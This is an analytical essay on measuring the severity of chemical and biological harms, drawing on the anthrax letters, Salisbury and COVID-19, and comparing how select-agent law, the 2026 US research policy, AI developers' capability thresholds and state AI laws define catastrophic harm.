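Harm to national security is harder to measure in money. Military readiness is better measured by the share of a force that can do its job, and for how long. In spring 2020, COVID-19 infected about 1,270 of the roughly 4,800 crew of the USS *Theodore Roosevelt*, one of the US Navy's 11 aircraft carriers. One sailor died, and the ship spent nearly two months in port at Guam. The number of deaths is a poor measure of this kind of harm, because an illness that kills very few people can still keep a ship out of action, and healthy sailors have to isolate too.

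Chemical and biological attacks can also leave governments unsure for years who was responsible. Pruitt, writing for the History channel, reports that investigators of the anthrax letters first focused on the scientist Steven Hatfill, who was eventually cleared and won a $5.8 million settlement in 2008. The FBI then concluded that another government scientist, Bruce Ivins, had sent the letters. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The FBI replied that its case rested on other evidence as well.

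The Salisbury investigation moved faster, but ministers still began with two explanations, that Russia had carried out the attack or that it had lost control of its nerve agent. Hughes thought the Kremlin had accepted that others would blame Russia and wanted a public show of power, according to Newswav's *Vladimir Putin ordered Skripal novichok poisonings in show of ‘Russian power’*. The inquiry's conclusion complicates the common view that states choose such weapons because they are easy to deny.

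Uncertainty about the attacker adds to the harm. Hughes noted that officials in March 2018 couldn't know whether the Salisbury attack was the first of several. Police also kept details of the suspects' movements from public health officials, because a hostile state might have tried to obtain them. Hughes judged this reasonable and did not think sharing the details would have prevented the poisonings in Amesbury. In another case, however, such secrecy could delay a needed warning.

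Escalation to war is the most extreme possibility and the hardest to include in a rating. Suppose an attack kills one person and has a 1% chance of leading to a war that kills 100,000. The war adds 1,000 expected deaths, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess about the 1%. There are too few similar cases to estimate that chance well. After the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, the response was limited to expulsions, sanctions and criminal charges, and Russia expelled diplomats in return. That case ended without fighting, but it is weak evidence about what would happen after another attack.

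Whether an attack leads to war depends on further decisions by governments, so it makes sense to keep escalation out of the main score. A short note can describe the risk and the conditions that would increase it, such as a large death toll, a poorly supported accusation or an existing conflict between the countries involved.

### Trust, stigma and schooling

Trust affects how well people follow health advice, so losing it can make the next emergency deadlier. After the anthrax letters, postal workers had reasons to doubt what they were told. Health officials had underestimated the risk to them, and treatment advice changed as doctors learned more. At one site, managers delayed releasing test results that a union had requested. Workers also believed that Congress had received better protection than they had. GAO notes that many workers had distrusted postal managers for years, so the attack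 made an existing problem worse.

*Reopening Public Facilities After a Biological Attack* (National Research Council, 2005) found that the people in charge of different contaminated sites earned different degrees of confidence in their safety announcements. This suggests that at least part of the damage to trust depends on how leaders behave.

Whether people follow official advice is one practical measure of trust. Shepard, Soriano-Gabarro and colleagues (2002), in *Antimicrobial Postexposure Prophylaxis for Anthrax*, found that only 44% of people kept to their 60-day course of antibiotics. The figure was 64% at Brentwood, where two workers had died, and 21% at a New York sorting centre. These figures reflect more than trust, because side effects were common, though rarely serious, and people who thought they were in greater danger had more reason to continue.

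Surveys measure trust more directly, but they can't easily show what changed it. The Pew Research Center found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, and 73% in October 2023. The pandemic and political division over masks and vaccines probably each explain part of that fall, which might have been smaller under a different government with the same virus.

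Stigma is harm to people whom others associate with a disease. The FBI recorded about 160 anti-Asian hate crimes in 2019 and about 280 in 2020. These counts include only crimes that victims reported and police forces passed on, so they leave out insults, lost customers and patients who hide their symptoms. They may show whether stigma rose or fell, but not how much there was.

The data on schooling are better because many countries already tested their pupils. In the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, average mathematics scores fell by almost 15 points between 2018 and 2022, which the OECD equates to about three-quarters of a year of learning. The OECD found no clear difference in trends between countries that closed schools briefly, such as Sweden, and those that closed them for longer, so school closures may not explain the fall. Illness, disrupted home life and declines that began before 2020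 may all have contributed.

These measures have no common unit, and converting them to money would make the damage harder to understand. A rating can instead list each measure's value before and after the event. It should also cover several years, since a child who falls behind at seven may still be behind at fifteen.

### Harm from the agent and harm from the response

Critics of lockdowns often attribute most of the economic damage of COVID-19 to government policy. If they are right, a severity rating based on that damage would be too high for a country that responded differently. Closures certainly did harm of their own, which the UK government (2025) acknowledges in its plans for a tool that estimates how many people are vulnerable in an emergency. For pandemics, it wants the tool to cover households that measures such as lockdowns may hurt, as well as those at risk from the disease.

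The best evidence from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that fear caused more of the economic damage than legal restrictions did. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared nearby American businesses under different rules. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, of which legal restrictions explained only 7. In another study, bank records showed that spending fell by about 29% in Denmark, which closed much of its economy in spring 2020, and by about 25% in Sweden, which did not.

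Both studies cover only the early weeks, when fear was highest. Restrictions may have mattered more later, when many people would have gone back to normal if allowed. Voluntary caution also depends partly on what governments tell people. Families have no choice when the authorities close a school, unlike customers who decide to stay away from a restaurant.

Preparedness also changes the size of the cascade. Cutler and Summers estimated that testing 100,000 people, then isolating those infected and tracing their contacts, would cost about $6 million and prevent death and serious illness valued at $176 million, a return of nearly 30 to 1. However, the $6 million seems to cover only the tests. They thought contact tracing might raise the national cost from $75 billion to $100 billion, and the same proportional increase here would lower the return to about 22 to 1. The estimate also assumes that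 three-quarters of people who test positive would quarantine. Even with half the estimated benefit, the program would still be excellent value, which implies that a country without such a system would suffer far more from the same virus.

Officials can also do harm by being too cautious or not cautious enough. After the anthrax letters, GAO concluded that agencies facing an uncertain, possibly deadly risk should choose the action that poses the least risk to people. The two sorting centres had stayed open until doctors confirmed cases among their workers, and both CDC and the Postal Service accepted that they would have acted differently if they had understood the danger.

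Between March and June 2018, officials decided against warning the public not to pick up unfamiliar objects. The warning would have had to reach people in Salisbury, London and anywhere else the attackers might have been, and it would have suggested that a nerve agent could be on any surface. Hughes thought the decision was reasonable given what officials knew then, though he criticised them for not recording it. He also found it impossible to tell whether the warning would have saved Dawn Sturgess.

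These conclusions are compatible if alarm counts as a harm. Suppose closing a group of buildings for a day costs $5 million, and a statistical life is worth $7 million. If ten lives are at risk, closing is worthwhile when the chance of saving them is above about 7% (5 ÷ 70). If only one life is at risk, the chance has to be above about 71% (5 ÷ 7). A warning that frightens millions of people does more harm than closing the buildings, so the danger has to be greater or more likely to justify it.

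An assessor can separate the effects of the agent from those of the response by calculating the loss twice, once with the response the country would probably make and once with a better-prepared one. If the estimates are $10 billion and $4 billion, preparation could avoid $6 billion of the loss. The severity rating should use the $10 billion estimate, because it assumes the realistic response, and list the $4 billion estimate beside it.

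## How governments and AI developers write severity into their rules

A severity estimate matters most when a rule attaches a duty to it. A laboratory may have to register because of the harm a microbe could do if it escaped, and an AI company may have to add safeguards before releasing a model. The older rules cover laboratories and name the two features that NIST flags, transmissibility and a lack of countermeasures, while the newer ones cover AI models and mostly measure severity by casualties and financial losses.

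### The select agent law of 2002

In 2002, after the anthrax letters, Congress passed a law to control who may keep dangerous microbes and toxins. It told the US health secretary to list every agent that could pose a severe threat to public health. These are known as select agents. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* gives the criteria the secretary must consider:

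- what exposure does to human health;
- how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people;
- whether drugs and vaccines against it are available, and how well they work;
- anything else the secretary considers appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people.

US law therefore treated spread and countermeasures as reasons for special control more than 20 years before NIST's draft, but Congress gave the criteria no weights or cut-offs. The secretary has to consider contagiousness but can still list a toxin that isn't contagious if exposure is harmful enough. The secretary must also review the list at least every two years, which is useful because a new vaccine or fading immunity can change how much harm an agent would do.

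A laboratory must register to keep the agent, must have a lawful purpose for keeping it, and may give access only to people who need to handle it. The attorney general checks their names against criminal, immigration and national security databases, and the laboratory must resubmit the names at least every five years. Officials can inspect the site, and the laboratory must promptly report any theft or loss. Breaking the rules can cost an individual up to $250,000 and an organisation up to $500,000.

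Congress tried to keep these controls from interfering with medicine. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample is exempt if it reports the finding and then destroys or transfers the agent as the regulations require. In a public health emergency, the secretary can grant a 30-day exemption to people helping with the response and can extend it once.

A companion law, *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins* in the U.S. Code, covers threats to animals and plants. The agriculture secretary must consider an agent's effect on the "production and marketability" of farm products as well as on animal and plant health, so a disease like foot-and-mouth can qualify because it closes export markets. Another criterion, apparently added later, is whether listing the agent would hinder research on the disease so much that the harm would substantially outweigh the risk.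 The criteria for human diseases don't include this trade-off.

For its first decade, the select agent list did not rank agents by severity. In 2010 the White House ordered the two secretaries to pick out a smaller group, Tier 1, with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or "devastating effects to the economy, critical infrastructure, or public confidence". Tier 1 therefore reflects the risk of misuse as well as severity. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) put the tier into effect. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must, for example, assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access.

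### How CDC sorted agents into categories

CDC had already built a scoring system for a different purpose. In June 1999 it brought together experts in infectious disease, intelligence and law enforcement to decide which biological agents the health system should prepare for first. Rotz, Khan and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents*, describe how CDC staff then rated the agents in four areas:

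- public health impact, meaning illness and death;
- the potential to reach large numbers of people, which included spread from person to person;
- public fear and possible civil disruption;
- special preparedness needs, such as stockpiles, better surveillance and diagnostic tests.

CDC used the ratings to put each agent in category A, B or C, with A the highest priority. Spread between people raised an agent's priority but was not required for category A, where three of the six entries scored zero for it.

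The experts left out the likelihood that anyone would use a particular agent, because they had no information on it. In that respect the categories resemble severity as NIST defines it. But the second area also covered whether an attack could reach many people in practice, which NIST would treat as part of likelihood. CDC also left genetically engineered agents out of the final ranking because nobody could predict what they would be like or how to prepare for them.

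Rotz and colleagues expected the categories to change. Once the country had enough vaccine and good tests for a disease, the disease's score for preparedness needs would fall, lowering its overall rating. Eradicating a disease could raise its rating, because people would lose their immunity.

A lower CDC rating would not necessarily be a reason to take an agent off the select agent list. CDC rated agents to decide where to spend money on preparation, and less spending is needed once a stockpile is full. The select agent law is meant to keep agents secure, which may still be worthwhile when a vaccine exists, because some people would fall ill before they were vaccinated.

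### The US policy of July 2026

In July 2026 the US government issued the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) under an executive order from May 2025. The policy adopts a test for research that does not rely on a list of agents, and it ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes gain-of-function research in general as the study of altered microbes or toxins, which scientists use to predict how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines.

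The test has two parts, and research must meet both to lose its funding. First, the research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. Broadly, these make an agent more harmful, help it spread or infect new hosts, weaken the defences against it, or bring back an agent that no longer exists. Second, the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". NIST's flags also cover spread and countermeasures, but as properties an agent already has rather than changes an experiment might make to it.

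Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an article for a federation of research societies, writes that the policy shifts the focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The policy replaces the 2024 rules on risky research but leaves the select agent law in force. A laboratory may therefore have to use the select agent list to decide how to store an agent and the consequence test to decide which experiments it can do with federal money.

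The second part of the test is a severity threshold stated in words. The policy defines "significant negative societal consequences" as an event with substantially negative effects on one or more critical areas, including public health, agriculture, the economy, national security and the environment. One health example is uncontrolled spread that causes enough hospital admissions to impair the health system. An economic example is asset losses or trade restrictions that affect an important farm commodity. Moderate effects on several sectors, including tourism, can also count as significant when combined. Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic would surely meet the threshold.

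The definition also covers information hazards, which are risks from spreading true information. An experiment could therefore meet the second part because of what its published results might help someone do, even if the microbe never left the laboratory.

Research that might meet the definition can still get federal money if an independent review body first confirms that it does not meet it. A scientist who discovers mid-project that the work may qualify as dangerous must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current funding and their eligibility for more for up to five years. The policy bans purely computational research, including the development of AI models, only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has named as a concern. The policy also applies to proposals that include plans to make a biological agent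 designed on a computer.

### Why critics find the new test vague

The definition is close to circular, because it defines "significant negative" consequences as those that are "substantially negative". It gives no number of deaths, hospital admissions or dollars. A bad influenza season already fills hospital beds, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about how much worse a surge must be to impair the health system.

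Scientists made this complaint soon after the policy came out. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was harsher and thought the government intended to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

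The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down this research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), hospital infection specialists raised similar worries, and one asked what gap in the existing safeguards another committee would fill. If the critics are right, a rule meant to prevent severe events could make some of them more severe by leaving the world with fewer vaccines and drugs. The policy partly addresses this concern. It does not ban the development of essential countermeasures, and reviewers should weigh that benefit against the possible harm.

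Lists have a serious weakness too. A list can't include an agent that nobody has made or discovered, and an experiment can make a harmless microbe dangerous without changing its name. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, supports the policy partly for this reason, arguing that no number of lists could cover everything biology might produce. Still, a researcher can check a list in a minute and get the same answer as everyone else.

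RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) proposes keeping the consequence test but giving reviewers objective, defined criteria. This seems the best way forward, and the British assessments show that such criteria are possible. UKHSA has bands for critical-care days, so a US agency could define "impairs the health system" as a certain number of those days. Reviewers would still have to estimate the toll from a microbe that does not exist yet, but they would at least be trying to answer the same question.

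Much depends on the guidance that funding agencies write. The policy gives them 120 days in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, keeps projects that NIH has already flagged on hold until its guidance is ready. NIH does not seem to have published any yet. Meanwhile, the vague wording leaves scientists with paused projects unable to tell whether their work will ever resume.

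### What AI developers have promised

Most large AI developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. They can't easily use a list of agents, because one general-purpose model can answer questions about all of them. A threshold for chemical and biological weapons usually specifies how severe the result could be, as well as who might get help and how much the model would add to their abilities.

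Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023) and had revised it seven times by July 2026. The company describes the policy as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's lower chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, is for models that could help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

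COVID-19, which caused about 22 million excess deaths, is a very high threshold. A novel weapon expected to kill five million people would fall below CB-2, although its use could still be among the worst events in a century.

Anthropic has used its stronger safeguards since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It initially did so because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the lower threshold. The safeguards include programs called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, and tighter security against theft of the model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but that it could significantly help well-resourced actors if it had no safeguards.

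Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". The change may well have been an improvement, but it shows that a company can revise its own thresholds. Outsiders have begun to check some of these judgements. The biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

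OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" threshold includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's example is one comparable to an agent in category A of the classification that the CDC devised for planning in 1999.

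OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a model it rates High, and during development as well for one it rates Critical. It first treated a product as High for biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. It appears to have treated its later flagship models the same way.

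Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold if it would give actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold itself doesn't define "severe" with a number. The word "expected" makes it a measure of risk rather than severity alone, and "additional" means harm beyond what would be expected without the model. In August 2025, Google took extra precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached an early-warning level for this threshold.

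### What the laws on AI count

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to set a numerical threshold for catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute by, for example, giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon.

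New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments in 2026 seem to have changed it to match California's.

Both states require the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. Companies still choose their own capability thresholds, and neither state uses its figure to decide when a company must stop work on a model. A low figure makes sense in such a law because it only widens the range of events a company must consider and report. A rule that halted development would need a higher figure or much better evidence.

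The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the EU gives no figure for severity. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and must define and justify their own risk tiers. The code lists cascading effects and harm that is hard to reverse among the features that can make a risk systemic.

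| Rule | Harm that counts | Models treated as past it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Catastrophic damage, no number | Safeguards in use since Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Far beyond COVID-19 | Not Claude Mythos 5, in Anthropic's judgement |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High: ChatGPT agent and, apparently, later flagship models. Critical: none known for biology or chemistry |
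| Google DeepMind | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" | Early-warning level only, for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Sets no model threshold |
| New York RAISE Act | Apparently the same as California | Sets no model threshold |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety or society, no number | Each company sets its own tiers |

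### The same events under different thresholds

The table below compares these figures by applying them to past events. None of the events involved an AI model, so the table tests only whether the harm was large enough.

| Event | Harm | California | OpenAI | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 22 ill, 5 of whom died; about $500 million | No | No | No |
| Tokyo subway attack, 1995 | 12 deaths, 54 severe injuries | Yes | No | No |
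| Foot-and-mouth in Britain, 2001 | No human deaths; over £8 billion | Probably | No | No |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | 5,295 deaths on the official count | Yes | Yes | No |
| COVID-19 | 22.1 million excess deaths | Yes | Yes | No |

The Tokyo sarin attack meets California's threshold only because the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The anthrax letters do not meet it, despite the alarm and closures they caused. California's law has no equivalent of the "public confidence" criterion used for Tier 1 agents.

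Foot-and-mouth disease probably qualifies under California's rule, which counts damage to property. Hotels' lost income might not count, but the animals that officials slaughtered should. The British government paid farmers £1.4 billion for them, about $2 billion at the exchange rate of the time. OpenAI counts economic damage of any kind, including tourism losses, but the total is still far too small to meet its threshold.

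The lowest threshold is California's, at 50 deaths. COVID-19's estimated death toll is more than 400,000 times that figure, and the highest threshold, CB-2, is above even that toll. On the UK register's bands, 51 deaths score 3, while OpenAI's "thousands" and Anthropic's "far beyond COVID-19" both score 5. Two companies that both promise to prevent "catastrophic" harm can mean events that differ in size by a factor of thousands.

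The rules that count both people and money imply an exchange rate between them, as the register's bands do. California's is $20 million per casualty ($1 billion divided by 50). If OpenAI's figures mean at least 1,000 people or $100 billion, its rate is $100 million per person. Both are well above the $7 million that Cutler and Summers used for a life, and a casualty here may be an injury. By ordinary US practice, both rules therefore make the threshold harder to reach through economic damage than through deaths. On this reading of OpenAI's definition, a crop or livestock disease would have to cause $100 billion in damage to qualify.

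### Who names spread and countermeasures

| Rule | Names spread? | Names countermeasures? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent law | Yes | Yes | Registration, background checks and inspections |
| US research policy, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No federal funding |
| Anthropic | No | No | Blocked requests and tighter security |
| OpenAI | Only through CDC's category A | Only through CDC's category A | Safeguards before release, or during development |
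| Google DeepMind | No | No | Extra safeguards and security |
| California and New York | No | No | A published framework and incident reports |
| EU code of practice | Cascading effects only | No | Risk assessment and mitigation |

There is good reason for AI rules to count total harm instead of naming features, because a rule that covered only contagious agents would miss a disaster like Bhopal. In practice, though, a high threshold can still limit a rule mostly to contagious agents. CB-2 doesn't mention contagion, but it mostly concerns contagious agents, because it is hard to see how any other agent could do far more damage than COVID-19.

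Countermeasures are easier to overlook. A company that estimates total deaths has to assume some level of treatment, and it can greatly lower the estimate by assuming a vaccine will arrive quickly, which is still unrealistic for most threats. If the rule explicitly covered countermeasures, the company would have to state what it had assumed.

Qualitative criteria and casualty estimates work best together. Experts can often tell whether an agent spreads and whether a treatment exists before anyone has a reliable estimate of deaths. An assessor could use those answers to choose which scenarios need a full estimate, then use the casualty figure to decide whether the harm is large enough to require stronger safeguards.

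### Should the limit be a number for risk?

OpenAI and California put numbers on severity but not on likelihood. California's "foreseeable and material risk" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. Guidance for other industries has put numbers on both. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Its casualty threshold is almost the same as the one in California's law.

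Supporters of numerical limits point out that every developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it names one. Stating that level as a number would let the public debate it and compare it with the risks they accept from chemical plants or aircraft. A numerical limit would also account for access and safeguards, which a capability threshold leaves out. A model open to hundreds of millions of people probably creates more risk than an equally capable one open to a hundred vetted scientists. A safeguard that stops 99% of misuse cuts the added risk by 99% if attackers have no other route, without changing the model's capability.

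The main objection is that nobody can measure such small chances for a biological attack. If a regulator allows a model to add at most 10 expected deaths a year, and assumes one attempted attack a year that would kill 100,000 people if it succeeded, the model may raise the chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000. In Walsh's illustration, that chance rose by 1.2 percentage points, 120 times the limit. Yet the experiment behind that figure found no statistically significant difference.

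A bigger experiment would not easily solve the problem. If 50 people tried a harmless stand-in for some task with a model's help and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 people to try and all fail. Even less evidence supports the assumption of one attempt a year, because attacks are so rare.

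The result also depends on the assumed size of the event. If the regulator assumes 100 million deaths instead of 100,000, the permitted increase falls to 1 in 10 million. Epidemic deaths have such a heavy tail that neither figure is obviously wrong. A company that wanted to release its model could choose the smaller event and pass, and people might then trust the result more than they should because it looks precise.

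The risks allowed to individual companies can also add up. If ten developers were each allowed to create a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of a disaster, the combined yearly chance would be about 1 in 500, assuming the risks were independent. To limit the combined risk, a government would have to set a total and divide it among developers, and no government has done this for AI.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose that companies use risk estimates to help set their capability thresholds, but rely on the capability thresholds for most decisions about particular models until the estimates become more reliable. This suits biology, where *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found too little evidence to support a quantitative floor. Companies would also have to explain what level of risk they had in mind, and critics could challenge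 the assumptions.

Severity figures are much easier to defend than risk figures because they don't require guessing how many attackers there are or how often they succeed. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Google DeepMind could add a similar figure to its term "severe scale", and US agencies could add one to "significant negative societal consequences" in the guidance they still have to write.

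## How far severity ratings can be trusted

A government or company can set a precise severity threshold and still have little evidence about which scenarios would exceed it. Most of these scenarios have never happened, so assessors have to rely on a few past attacks, natural outbreaks, models and expert opinion.

Few chemical or biological attacks are on record, and most were small. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Chemical attacks such as the one on Ghouta have killed far more. But no modern attack is known to have started a large epidemic, so assessors can't check their estimates for transmissible agents against a comparable attack.

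Older cases help very little. In 1763 Jeffery Amherst, a British commander, plotted to spread smallpox among Native Americans. About a hundred of them died of it in the Ohio Country that year, but nobody knows how many of those deaths the plot caused, because the disease was spreading anyway.

Natural outbreaks are the usual stand-in for deliberate ones. For an agent that spreads easily, it matters little that a deliberate outbreak might start with more cases than a natural one. But natural outbreaks are a poor guide to an altered agent, because its fatality rate or resistance to existing immunity could be unlike anything on record.

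Models can work out what a set of inputs implies, but somebody has to supply the inputs. Where there are no data, experts guess.

### A fictional pandemic with 60 million deaths

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior leaders and experts discussed a fictional pandemic that an extremist group had started with an engineered virus. By the end of the scenario, the virus had caused about 857 million cases and 60 million deaths.

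The toll is an assumption of the exercise, not a finding. The organisers commissioned an epidemic model and chose its inputs, which their appendix lists. Some inputs were based on real data, such as the starting reproduction number of 2.4, which came from outbreaks of a related natural virus in 2022. Others had no source except the scenario itself, including the share of infected people who became severely ill (10%) and the day vaccination began (day 400). The model also assumed that nobody had any immunity.

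Because the inputs are public, anyone can see how much the toll depends on them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% of cases become severe, instead of 10% | At most 8.6 million deaths |
| Masks and distancing cut spread by 60%, instead of 40% | R falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks |
| The count stops a month earlier | Roughly half as many deaths |

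The first row follows from the rule that only severe cases could die. If 1% of 857 million cases were severe, no more than 8.6 million people could die, and fewer would if hospitals had enough ventilators. In the second row, 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96. The third row is approximate and based on growth in the scenario's last year, when deaths doubled about once a month. The scenario ends as vaccination begins, with the death toll at 60 million and still rising.

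The model's worldwide vaccination rate of 4 million doses a day looks too low. The appendix describes it as close to the peak for COVID-19, but the estimates by Watson and colleagues imply an average of about 15 million a day in the first year of vaccination, even without China. The low rate doesn't affect the figure of 60 million deaths, but it would make any forecast of the following months too pessimistic.

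The participants judged the scenario plausible, and their judgement has some value because they included specialists in biosecurity and counterterrorism. But the scenario they were given already included the toll of 60 million. That figure depends on inputs the organisers chose, so it is not independent evidence of severity. An exercise like this is good for finding out who would make decisions and what they would lack.

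### The 2008 critique of a government assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made a much more ambitious attempt to calculate the risk. A presidential directive required regular assessments of biological threats, and DHS completed the first in January 2006, according to the National Research Council. DHS then asked the council, which advises the US government on science, to review the assessment.

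The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the assessment's results. It also found needlessly complicated probability models and models far more detailed than the data could support. The committee thought DHS had paid too little attention to how officials would use the results to reduce risk. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed these faults.

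A more basic criticism was that DHS gave terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, as an engineer might for the failure of a valve, although terrorists can see a defence and change their plans. Suppose attackers choose scenario A, which would kill 1,000 people, 80% of the time, and scenario B, which would kill 800, the other 20%. The expected toll of an attack is 960. A new treatment then cuts the toll of A to 100. With fixed probabilities, the expected toll falls by 720, to 240. If the attackers notice and switch to B, it falls by only 160, to 800, so the model overstates the benefit more than fourfold.

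A severity rating mostly avoids this problem because it takes the scenario as given, but excessive detail can still make it less accurate. If a model multiplies ten inputs that are each typically wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. Splitting an estimate into more steps helps only if the assessor knows each step better than the whole. A model with three rough inputs can be as accurate as one with thirty, and its errors are much easier to find.

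DHS wrote a technical review of the council's draft (DHS (2008)). When the final report came out, DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions. The department would decide which criticisms were credible, and outsiders could not easily check whether it kept this promise because much of the work was secret.

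### What experts expect AI to change

Another approach is to ask many experts for numbers and publish the spread of answers. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, reached certain levels of ability.

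The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models met several conditions. One condition was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Epoch AI reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialities. Most of the experts who gave forecasts didn't expect a model to match the top team before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model had already done so by the time it published the study in July 2025.

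The experts were therefore badly wrong about the one thing in the study that anyone could check quickly. This doesn't show that their risk figures are too low, because a good score on a test may add less danger than they assumed. SecureBio, which built the test, says in its *2025 in Review* that how test scores translate into real-world risk is an open question (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026).

Ten years without such an epidemic would be weak evidence about which forecast is right, because that outcome is likely under both. Its probability is 97% if the true yearly chance is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%.

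A later study scored the forecasters on their predictions of the outcome of a randomised trial. The trial, run by the research organisation Active Site in mid-2025, tested whether access to LLMs improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

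The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together. Learning may explain this, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, and people in a group often move towards the middle. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

These studies measure likelihood far more than severity. A question about "more than 100,000" deaths doesn't distinguish a forecaster who expects 150,000 from one who expects 50 million. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also estimates the expected harm from attacks by individuals. The table compares the two approaches. In the second row, the number of deaths per epidemic is calculated from the other two figures.

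| Study | Rise in yearly chance | Deaths per epidemic | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% to 1.5% | At least 100,000 | At least 1,200 |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | 0.15% to 1.0% | About 1.4 million | 12,000 |

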